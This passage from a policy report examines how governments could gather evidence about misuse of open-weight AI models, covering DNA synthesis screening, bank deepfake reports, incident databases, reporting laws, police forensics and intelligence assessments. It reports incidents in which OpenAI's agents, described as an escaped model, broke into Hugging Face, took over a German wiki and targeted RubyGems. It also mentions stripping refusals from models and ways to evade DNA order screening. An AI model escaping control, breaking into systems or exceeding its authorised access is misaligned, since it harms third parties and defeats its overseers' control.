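| United Kingdom | Guidance issued in October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Nobody yet under the proposal |

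*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces American screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition of federal funding under President Biden, which President Trump cancelled by an order in May 2025. The replacement policy came 15 months after the order's deadline.

Under the November policy, a researcher who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose federal funding immediately and for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole institution. The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

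The U.S. Congress could close this gap by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would have the Commerce Department regulate suppliers directly. The House has a similar bill. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for compulsory screening, as described in the Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Both industries would benefit from the proposal, though that doesn't make it a bad one. Manufacturers that already screen would no longer compete with rivals that don't pay for screening, and the duty would fall on DNA suppliers rather than AI companies.

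In February, a minister confirmed that Britain's screening guidance was voluntary, according to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026). Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026) reported in August that the government had since begun to plan stricter rules. The Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026), published the same day, adds that the law might require customer checks and reports of suspicious activity. Officials have also had to commission a survey, run by DSIT and RAND Europe, to find out how far suppliers and users follow the guidance.

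Screening rules differ between EU countries, and some countries have none, according to a proposal published by the Council of the EU. The Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties, including for machines that make DNA, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. The act was still a proposal when the Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* was updated in August 2026.

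Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. This incentive would be weakest for suppliers with no American customers.

### What the DNA records miss

The most obvious gap is suppliers that do not screen. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) reports that the funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to check both orders and customers by 2030. That figure is a target, not an estimate of how many do so now.

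The same strategy calls for enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers would let an order through. The November policy partly conflicts with this, because the government will publish a list of approved suppliers. Universities need the list to comply, but attackers could infer from it which suppliers may have weak checks. If they move to unapproved suppliers, reports to the FBI could fall even if the number of attempts stays the same.

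Benchtop synthesizers let customers make DNA in their own laboratories without a supplier checking each order. The new policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. It applies only to new machines, as the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall points out in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Manufacturers are encouraged but not obliged to buy back or exchange old ones. The 2024 framework asked makers to track machines when they passed to new users, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, but ownership records do not show what a machine has made.

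Other routes produce no suspicious order. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that buyers could split an order into pieces too short for the policy to cover and spread them across several companies. Gronvall adds that scientists can alter existing DNA instead of having new DNA made.

Suppliers also have no shared database of refused orders, so a customer refused by one company can try another that doesn't know about the refusal. Reports to the FBI may let the government connect the two attempts, but the FBI would have to pass the information on to warn the second supplier. However, a shared database would reveal confidential research and could blacklist an innocent customer because of one company's mistake.

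The reporting duties that NTI and CITI Program describe include nothing about AI. Adding a question about AI use to the form would not help much, because the supplier has no way to know whether a customer used a model and an attacker would not volunteer it. The FBI is better placed to record this. If agents examine a customer's computer while investigating a flagged order, they could note whether they found a model, which one it was, and whether the customer had asked it about the order.

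### Bank reports and deepfakes

Financial institutions have reported suspicious customers to governments for much longer than DNA suppliers have. In the United States, a bank that suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more must generally file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) within 30 days of detecting it. The bank keeps a copy of the report and the supporting documents for five years. The law forbids the bank to tell the customer about the report. Police can search the reports, which are not public.

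On 13 November 2024, FinCEN issued an alert about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video, audio or text made with AI. It asked banks to write "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in a particular field of any report in which they suspected a deepfake. Analysts can then find these reports by searching for that term, without guessing which words each bank used.

FinCEN had already seen more reports of suspected deepfakes in 2023 and 2024, often involving false identity documents that criminals used to open accounts. Its alert listed warning signs, such as a customer who blames technical trouble during a live video check and tries to switch to another means of communication. It is unclear how many reports have included the phrase since then, or how many cases it has helped solve. The phrase shows only that a bank suspected AI, not which model made the fake.

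Tagging works best when the criminal shows the fake to the bank. It works poorly when a fraudster poses as a supplier and sends a company a letter with a new account number, because the bank sees only an ordinary customer paying an invoice. Even if the company later complains and hands over the letter, the bank cannot tell whether a model wrote it.

The FBI collects complaints directly from victims through its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Its report for 2025 lists more than 22,000 complaints linked to AI, roughly 2 percent of about a million, with losses of nearly $900 million. These figures depend heavily on what victims noticed. Victims may mention AI if they recognise a cloned voice or a fake video of a celebrity, but they have no reason to if they were deceived by a well-written letter. Others may blame AI for a fraud that a person carried out unaided, so the true number could be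 higher or lower.

The losses also do not measure marginal risk, because some victims would have lost the same money to a fraud that did not use AI. Like the bank reports, the total does not separate losses involving open-weight models from those involving closed ones.

### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

Suppose that in 2029 the FBI announces that reports of flagged DNA orders have risen by a fifth. The number of flagged orders depends on four quantities:

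flagged orders = lawful orders × share flagged by mistake + attempts × share detected

The table shows three ways to get almost the same rise. An attempt is an order from someone who means harm. All the numbers are invented, and the number of attempts is far higher than anyone should expect so that the effect is visible.

| | Lawful orders | Share flagged by mistake | Attempts | Share detected | Flagged orders |
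|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 100 | 80% | 10,080 |
| Second year, if trade grew | 1,200,000 | 1.0% | 100 | 80% | 12,080 |
| Second year, if screening became more sensitive | 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 100 | 95% | 12,095 |
| Second year, if attempts rose | 1,000,000 | 1.0% | 2,600 | 80% | 12,080 |

Attempts would have to increase 26-fold to raise the count as much as a 20 percent growth in trade would. If attempts doubled from 100 to 200, the count would rise by 80, or less than 1 percent, which nobody would notice. The total is therefore a poor way to detect a rise in attempts, which is what a government most wants to know about.

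Officials could tell these explanations apart with a few more numbers, the simplest being the total number of orders screened. If trade grew, the flagged share would stay at about 1.0 percent, while in the other two cases it would rise to about 1.2 percent. Officials could distinguish those two cases by running the second year's orders through the first year's software. It would flag 10,080 orders again if only the screening had changed, or 12,080 if attempts had risen.

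The old software would also flag more orders if lawful customers had changed what they buy. During an outbreak of bird flu, for instance, many laboratories would order pieces of the virus. Officials would need to know how many of the flagged customers the supplier cleared, how many it refused and how many the FBI investigated. They would also have to match customers across suppliers, because one person refused by five companies would otherwise be counted as five people.

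Even a confirmed rise in attempts would not show that an open-weight model caused it, because closed models may have improved in the same months. A few cases in which investigators found the model on a customer's computer could be more useful than a precise national total of attempts.

The financial figures have the same problem. The number of tagged bank reports may rise because criminals make more deepfakes, because banks buy better detection software, or because more employees have heard of the tag. FinCEN could check by taking a random sample of fraud reports from each year, tagged or not, and having the same reviewers look for signs of AI in all of them. Old reports would often lack the necessary detail, so the comparison would work better if banks began keeping copies of the suspicious images and recordings now.

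## Incident databases and mandatory incident reports

Incident reports depend on somebody believing that an AI system caused harm. Volunteers, researchers and the OECD collect such cases in public databases. Laws in California and the EU also require some developers to report serious incidents to the government, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Open-weight models are hard to find in either kind of record, because journalists often can't learn which model was involved and developers are often unable to find out that an incident happened.

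### Databases built from the news

The AI Incident Database indexes harms and near misses from AI systems in use. Anyone can submit a link to a news story. Editors decide whether the story describes a new incident or one already listed, and they review submissions with full details first. People who are unsure whether an event qualifies are encouraged to submit it anyway, so the number of entries depends partly on how many people submit reports.

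In a separate step, two annotators from a Georgetown University research centre independently classified every incident using one set of categories, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*. Colleagues reviewed their work and checked a random selection again. These checks catch careless labelling but can't supply facts missing from the news story. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 entries for *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about the technical details of the system involved.

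The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news coverage rather than relying on volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it takes events from Event Registry, a service that groups articles about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it could have. Because GPT-4o processes only the events that GPT-4o mini keeps, this second check reduces false alarms but can't recover relevant events that were discarded by mistake.

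Even with a perfect filter, the monitor would measure news coverage rather than incidents themselves. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's stories into 14 themes, including cyberattacks and child safety, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. A theme's share can fall while the underlying problem stays the same. For example, if 100 of 1,000 stories concern cyberattacks one year, and the next year has the same counts plus 200 more stories about child safety, the share for cyberattacks drops from 10 percent to 8.3 percent.

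The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds detail to the AI Incident Database's entries. It rates the severity of harm in ten categories, names the organisations allegedly involved, and gives a confidence level for the analysis. Because it uses the same entries, it cannot independently confirm a trend found in the database.

### How often an entry names the model

No one appears to have published a count of how many entries in any of these databases name the model involved, or how many of those models are open-weight. Three well-known cases in the AI Incident Database illustrate the difficulty, although they are too few to be representative.

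In 2023, lawyers in New York filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers disclosed that they had used ChatGPT, which is a closed model. The same year, a Belgian man killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. Journalists traced the chatbot to GPT-J, an open-weight model, but Chai ran it as a service, so there was a company to ask about it. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. The public still does not know what software made the fakes, so the case's entry in an incident database would be the same if the criminals had run an open-weight model on their own machines.

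With little work, a government could produce the missing count of entries that name an open-weight model. A language model can apply new categories to old entries, according to the AI Incident Database, and people could check a sample by hand. If 30 entries in a random sample of 300 named an open-weight model, the true share of entries in the database would probably lie between 7 and 13 percent, but the share of actual incidents involving these models could be much higher.

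### What the laws count as an incident

California's SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights and a developer's loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The fourth is harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

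Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers narrowed the list of reportable incidents by limiting the duty to report hacking to cases of physical harm. Reporting unauthorised access also makes little sense for an open-weight model, because anyone can get the files without breaking in.

The EU's definition is broader. It covers events that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The table compares the main duties, based on summaries by the think tank Brookings and the law firms Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), Fisher Phillips and act legal (*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

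| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent public threat | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
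| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Who else may see it | Governor, legislature, federal government, relevant state agencies | The public, through annual reports by the new office | Not the general public |

California counts a model as "frontier" only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. It is unclear which Chinese open-weight models exceed that threshold. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and publishing the weights does not exempt a developer from Article 55.

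California asks for four things in an incident report, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. Neither state asks for the model's name. A developer would probably include it in the description, but members of the public can also report incidents in both states, and they may not know it. Developers who sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice are asked to identify the model involved.

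Outsiders will see little of these reports because California exempts them from its public records law. CalMatters (2025) notes that officials may remove whatever a company calls a trade secret even from the copies that legislators receive.

### Reports made in 2026

No government appears to have published statistics from these schemes yet. California's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's law takes effect. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* shows no summary filed so far. The public knows only what journalists have learned by asking about particular incidents, which were accidents involving closed models.

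The most serious incident was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which OpenAI reported to the EU's AI Office. Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". This follows from how California lawmakers defined a reportable incident, since nobody was physically hurt. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the EU might not be able to count on a report next time either.

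In May, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki and posted about 18,000 messages. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported this. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover of a German* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesperson, asked about the wiki on 7 September, said the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the takeover. The spokesperson may have meant the earlier report about Hugging Face.

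Euractiv also confirmed with the Commission that OpenAI had filed no formal report about a third incident, in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry. Independent security researchers had made the incident public. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit flaws.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki takeover met the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. To make companies less reluctant to report in such cases, the Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. It also expects signatories to consider near misses when they assess risks, although the Act never mentions near misses.

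These incidents have led to demands for stricter rules. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), and in September Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission could open formal investigations in December, with fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) says that California still has to get enough information about serious incidents to the government, among other tasks. Rules written in response to accidents inside OpenAI may improve the evidence about closed models but add little about open-weight ones.

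### Who would report misuse of a downloaded model

Suppose a criminal downloads GLM-5.3, removes its refusals and uses it to break into a European hospital. Doctors lose access to medical records and a patient dies. This is a serious incident under the EU's definition, which includes incidents that lead to a death only indirectly.

If GLM-5.3 counts as a model with systemic risk, Z.ai would have to report the death, but only if it learned that its model was involved. The hospital's investigators probably couldn't tell whether it was. Hennis notes that the Code suggests developers monitor software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use their models. That could turn up a published derivative or a malicious program that names GLM-5.3, but not a private copy on the criminal's server.

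The duty to report would not pass to anyone better informed. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original, and abliteration takes almost none. Article 55 places no duty on Hugging Face for hosting the files, or on a cloud company that rented out the machine. If the attack put patients' data at risk, the hospital would have to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. The notice has to describe the breach and its consequences, but not the software the attacker used.

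In California the same death would probably not be a critical safety incident. The developer had not lost control of the model in the law's sense, because a person directed the attack, and one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe. This would also be true if the criminal had used Claude. The law would also not cover most of the fraud, hacking and abuse imagery that companies describe in their voluntary threat reports.

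An open-weight model is more likely to appear in an official report when a lawful business has used it. Article 73 of the AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" systems, such as software that decides which emergency patients doctors see first, to report serious incidents. Freshfields explains that this duty is separate from the one in Article 55. The company reporting an incident knows whether it built its system on an open-weight model such as Llama or Qwen. A government could learn a good deal from such reports about accidents with open-weight models, but very little about crime.

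### What aviation and medicine do differently

Older industries have had decades to make incident reports useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries on features such as who reports, whether reporting is mandatory, and whether reporters can stay anonymous.

If incidents involving self-hosted models doubled, the models could have become more dangerous, or twice as many people could be running them. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can supply a total for how much the models are used. Aviation authorities know how many flights there are. If accidents rise from 20 to 24 while flights rise from 10 million to 12 million, the rate is still two per million and flying has not become more dangerous. The developer of a closed model could supply a similar total, such as the number of requests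 it answered.

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must all report certain deaths and injuries involving medical devices, so a hospital can report a fault that the manufacturer has not noticed. The AI laws put the duty to report mainly on the developer, which is among the parties least likely to know about an incident involving a self-hosted model. Extending the duty to inference providers would help most, though it would still not cover people who run models at home.

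Aviation also protects people who admit mistakes. Pilots, flight attendants and mechanics have sent more than a million confidential reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, according to Turri and Dzombak (2022). NASA runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. California protects AI developers' employees who raise concerns. But a small company whose own copy of Qwen has leaked customers' data gets no such protection, and it has strong reasons not to disclose the leak.

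Crash investigators can identify an aircraft from its registration and the serial numbers on its parts. In computer security, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list similarly gives each publicly known software flaw a standard name. Someone reporting an incident with an unmodified open-weight model could identify the model just as reliably by its file hash, if they have the files. For a derivative, they could often give only the name of the parent model.

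Open-weight models running on private machines therefore lack the first three features, and have the fourth only when somebody recovers the files. Identification is the easiest to improve. The public databases and the official forms could include fields for the model involved, whether its weights were public, who was running it and how the reporter knows. Many answers would be "unknown", but officials could at least count those answers.

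## Intelligence agencies and police

Most of the records covered so far depend on somebody noticing a model and choosing to report it. Intelligence agencies and police can intercept messages, recruit informants, and break into or seize a suspect's computer. They can therefore examine a self-hosted model against its owner's wishes, which almost nobody else can lawfully do. UK AISI's description of downloaded copies as running "on private systems beyond monitoring" is less true of people the police already suspect than of the general population.

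### What each method can reach

Suppose a small group downloads a Qwen model and runs it on a computer in a flat. An agency that taps the flat's internet connection might notice the download, since a model with 32 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 16 gigabytes. But encryption normally hides which file was downloaded, and many video games are larger. The tap won't pick up the group's prompts, because the model runs on their own computer. It is more useful for monitoring what members tell one another, if the agency can read their messages.

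The agency has to break into the computer itself to see the prompts, which is much harder if the group keeps it offline. An informant in the group could explain why it wants the model and whether it relies on it, which may not be clear from the files alone. But informants can misunderstand what they see, or exaggerate because someone is paying them.

| Method | What it can show about a self-hosted model | Main weakness |
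|---|---|---|
| Intercepted communications | Plans, and what people tell each other about the model | Local prompts never cross the network |
| Hacking the computer | Prompts and answers as the user exchanges them | Requires a known target and a way in |
| Informants | The group's purpose and how much it uses the model | Informants may be wrong or dishonest |
| Foreign procurement documents | Which models an army or police force wants | A plan to buy is not proof of use |
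| Seized computers | The model, changes to it, and sometimes the conversations | Police need a reason to seize the computer |

### What a seized computer can show

Forensic examiners first copy the whole disk so that their work does not alter the original. Model files are easy to find because they are large and come in a few common formats. Examiners can identify the model from its hash or its weights. Many programs for running models save conversations, often with the date and time. Fragments of a conversation may survive after the user deletes it.

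Encryption is the biggest obstacle. If a suspect's computer is on when police arrive, its memory may hold the latest conversation and the disk's encryption key, and switching it off can erase both. British police can serve a notice that makes it a crime to withhold the key. American courts disagree about whether forcing a suspect to reveal a password violates the right against self-incrimination.

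Finding a model does not prove that anyone misused it. Police in Wisconsin found the prompts and the generated pictures alongside the image model on Steven Anderegg's laptop, so prosecutors could link the model directly to the alleged crime. In a bomb plot, investigators would need to know what the suspect asked, whether the answer was correct, and whether he acted on it. Police do not seem to have established all this for a self-hosted model in any public terrorism case.

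Forensic laboratories could measure the share of seized computers that hold an open-weight model, a statistic no other source offers. Searching for model files would add little work to each examination. If a laboratory checked 300 computers from fraud cases and found no models, the true share among such computers would probably be below 1 percent. The figure would describe only the fraudsters police catch, who may be less careful than the rest, but the total number of computers checked would be known.

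### Legal limits at home

Agencies have much more freedom to spy on foreigners abroad than on people at home. To wiretap someone in the United States for intelligence purposes, agents must normally persuade a special court that the target is probably working for a foreign power, a term that includes foreign terrorist groups. An American extremist acting alone would rarely qualify, so the FBI would need an ordinary criminal warrant. In Britain, a minister and an independent judicial commissioner must normally both approve a warrant to intercept someone's communications.

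Downloading a model is legal and does not by itself give police grounds for a warrant. Monitoring everyone who downloads one would also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a million people have a model that does not refuse harmful requests, and 20 of them are planning an attack. If a monitoring program flagged 90 percent of the plotters and one in a thousand of the others, it would flag 18 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so fewer than 2 percent of its suspects would be guilty. Police would do better to start with evidence of intent, such as a threat or a tip from a relative, and then check whether the suspect has a model.

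### Foreign militaries

The best-known early case came from published research. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's (PLA) leading research academy, had adapted Meta's Llama into a military tool called ChatBIT. They had described it in a paper that June. The paper did not show that any military unit used ChatBIT. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company could do little to enforce them once the researchers had the weights.

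Evidence from purchasing records came next. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen Chinese military tenders from that year mentioning DeepSeek, but only one mentioning Qwen. The records in the November 2026 report by two US House committees cover more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of them:

- October 2024: Zhipu's GLM models for a military office network.
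- January 2026: servers for a command system that could run both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- May 2026: DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models for developing software and agents on a network without internet access.
- 2 July 2026: DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and assist with clinical decisions.
- 10 July 2026: DeepSeek for a cyber range, where personnel practise on computer systems. The notice asked for support for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

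These notices are good evidence that the PLA wants to run open-weight models on its own machines, where no developer could observe them. They are weaker evidence about operations, and the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The records may also overrepresent routine work, because an army has good reason not to advertise its most sensitive purchases.

The committees also reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. They inferred from this, with "moderate confidence", that the company and the unit have a line of communication, but they did not say what the visits were about. In American intelligence reports, a confidence level describes how good the evidence is, not how probable the conclusion is. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3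 and delayed the release of its weights that month, but the timing could be a coincidence.

This evidence does little to justify restricting the publication of Chinese models. Zhipu or DeepSeek could give the PLA the weights privately, so publication adds little to its capabilities. ChatBIT was different because Meta's release gave the researchers a foreign model they might not otherwise have had. Now that many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, withholding American weights would hinder the PLA less than it would have in 2024. Publication matters more for armies and security services in countries that can't build such models themselves.

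### What official threat assessments say

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published unusually specific judgements about open models. Its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources. The report uses a standard British scale that assigns a range of probabilities to each phrase about likelihood.

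| Judgement | NCSC's wording | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
| Most groups other than highly capable states will focus on using or adapting commercial and open-source models | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI tools will give more states and other groups the ability to break into computers | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Publishing capable open-source models makes it easier to build similar models and specialised tools, for defence as well as attack | Likely | 55–75% |
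| Someone will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks by 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% |

The third judgement is the most relevant to marginal risk, and the more cautious of the two about open models. The fourth proved to be a miss when OpenAI's escaped model broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. One such miss does not discredit the NCSC, since events rated at 25 to 35 percent should happen about three times in ten. But secret intelligence is more useful for learning what hostile groups are doing now than for predicting how fast models will improve.

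The NCSC's warnings became more urgent in November 2026, when it told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years and judged that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out (The Straits Times, *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, 2026). In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency called it "highly likely" that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered software flaws. These judgements concern AI in general, so they don't help much in deciding what to do about open weights.

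In June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) thinks the agencies no longer believe that anyone can keep powerful hacking abilities from attackers. If he is right, they would want evidence about open-weight models mainly to judge how long defenders have left to prepare.

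The latest American assessment, by the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026), is older and used information available up to 14 March, before the release of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. It judged China the most capable competitor in AI and noted that AI had been used to influence targeting in recent wars, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

Topics can also disappear from such documents. In 2025 the American agencies judged that the PLA "likely" planned to use language models to create fake news and imitate personas, as Dawn reported. That autumn, OpenAI found a user linked to Chinese law enforcement planning a covert campaign against a Japanese politician. But the 2026 assessment left disinformation out of its discussion of AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). A commentary in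 The National Interest (2026) also criticised the assessment for hedging on specific cyber operations under way. The agencies offer policymakers further information in a classified setting, so they may say more there. An official with only the public version should not treat an omission as a finding that the threat is small.

### Crime and terrorism

Europol, the EU's police agency, warned in its March 2025 assessment of organised crime that autonomous AI could eventually lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI. Europol's casework is firmer evidence than this forecast. In February 2025, it announced an operation led by Danish police against a man who made and distributed AI-generated child abuse images. Police identified 273 suspects, most of them through his platform. Investigations like this can lead police from one seller to many computers, each of which may hold a model.

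Several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches in late September and early October 2026. The House Committee on Homeland Security cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If investigators confirm this, the breaches will be among the most serious known attacks involving such a model. Investigators would still need to establish whether the tool used a private copy of the model or a hosted service, which might have logs.

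In the known American terrorism-related cases, the useful records came from AI services. After a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs in May 2025, the FBI found records from an AI chat application showing that he had researched explosives. If he had used a local model, his own devices might have been the only place to look for such records.

The US agencies think the most likely terrorist attacker is someone already in the country and acting alone. Teenagers accounted for a significant share of the Islamist plots there in 2025. Lone attackers are hard for intelligence agencies to find because they may never contact a known group, but they often consume terrorist propaganda online, and some talk about their plans. They would leave these traces whether or not they used an AI model.

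It is uncertain how many terrorists would benefit from an open-weight model. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses of generative AI remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable technology to sophisticated inventions. This is a good reason not to assume that every new model will lead to new attacks. But small open-weight models are becoming cheap and easy to adapt, so this preference may not keep terrorists from using them for long. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Police would find such a gradual change much harder to measure than a single AI-assisted attack.

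*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee et al., 2026) discusses how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. To test predictions like these, investigators would have to record which model the attacker used, where it came from, whether someone had removed its refusals, and what help it gave. If police added these questions to their procedures now, they would be less likely to lose this information in the confusion after an attack.

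Early findings about an attacker's use of AI could have large political effects. A Breaking Defense (2026) opinion article warns that a major AI-enabled attack could lead to compulsory data collection, surveillance and restrictions on distributing models. For example, police might announce within a day of an attack that the attacker had an uncensored Llama model on his laptop. If examiners found weeks later that he had learned everything important from videos, legislators might already be considering a ban.

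### From a secret finding to a public decision

An agency might learn from an informant that a group is using a modified GLM model to attack water companies. The agency normally controls who may see the report. If it published the details, the group could identify the informant, who might then be killed. Analysts can instead write a version that leaves out the source and share it with officials who have security clearance.

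In the United States, these officials can include model testers, because CAISI can already work in classified environments and the White House's early-review scheme relies on classified benchmarks.

Testers could also produce public evidence for part of the secret intelligence. In the water company example, they could test whether the GLM model can attack the control equipment such companies use, then publish the result without mentioning the informant. Anyone with the weights and the equipment could repeat the test. If the attack worked, it would show that the danger is real, though not that the group exists. Publishing a test of only that equipment might alert the group, so the testers would be wise to include several other kinds.

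The House committees used both public and secret evidence. Their investigation involved classified briefings and company documents, and their report has a classified annex that readers have to take on trust. The report's account of the PLA relies partly on procurement notices, which readers can assess for themselves.

The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that the equipment was dangerous, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think carriers ignored the warning because the equipment was cheap and worked. Secrecy may also have contributed. That committee too kept some of its evidence in a classified annex, so carriers could not fully examine the reasons for giving up a cheap supplier.

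Courts are also wary of secret evidence. When the US Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale or closure in January 2025, it relied on the public record and did not consider the classified material the government had submitted. A ban on publishing weights would probably face a similar free-speech challenge, so the government would need enough public evidence to win without classified material. British law generally bars intercepted communications from being used as evidence in court.

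### Whether to trust evidence that outsiders cannot see

The best argument for relying on secret evidence is that some threats may leave no other trace before an attack. A government that ignored an informant's report because it could not publish it might miss such a threat. Secret evidence can also be right when outsiders doubt it. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the American and British governments released intelligence that an attack was coming, but many people were not convinced.

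American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion is a counterexample. In October 2002 American agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. They were wrong, and the public version of their assessment left out some of the doubts in the secret version. Outsiders could not see how weak the evidence was until after the war had begun.

Errors in agency reports are easier to catch when readers can check the claims against public information. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, published by the NSA, CISA and FBI in September 2026, accused six Chinese developers of training their models on answers from American ones, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025.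 But OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may just have got the dates wrong, since DeepSeek could have copied those models later. Readers could spot the mistake only because release dates are public, and they have no similar way to check the claim about the Chinese government.

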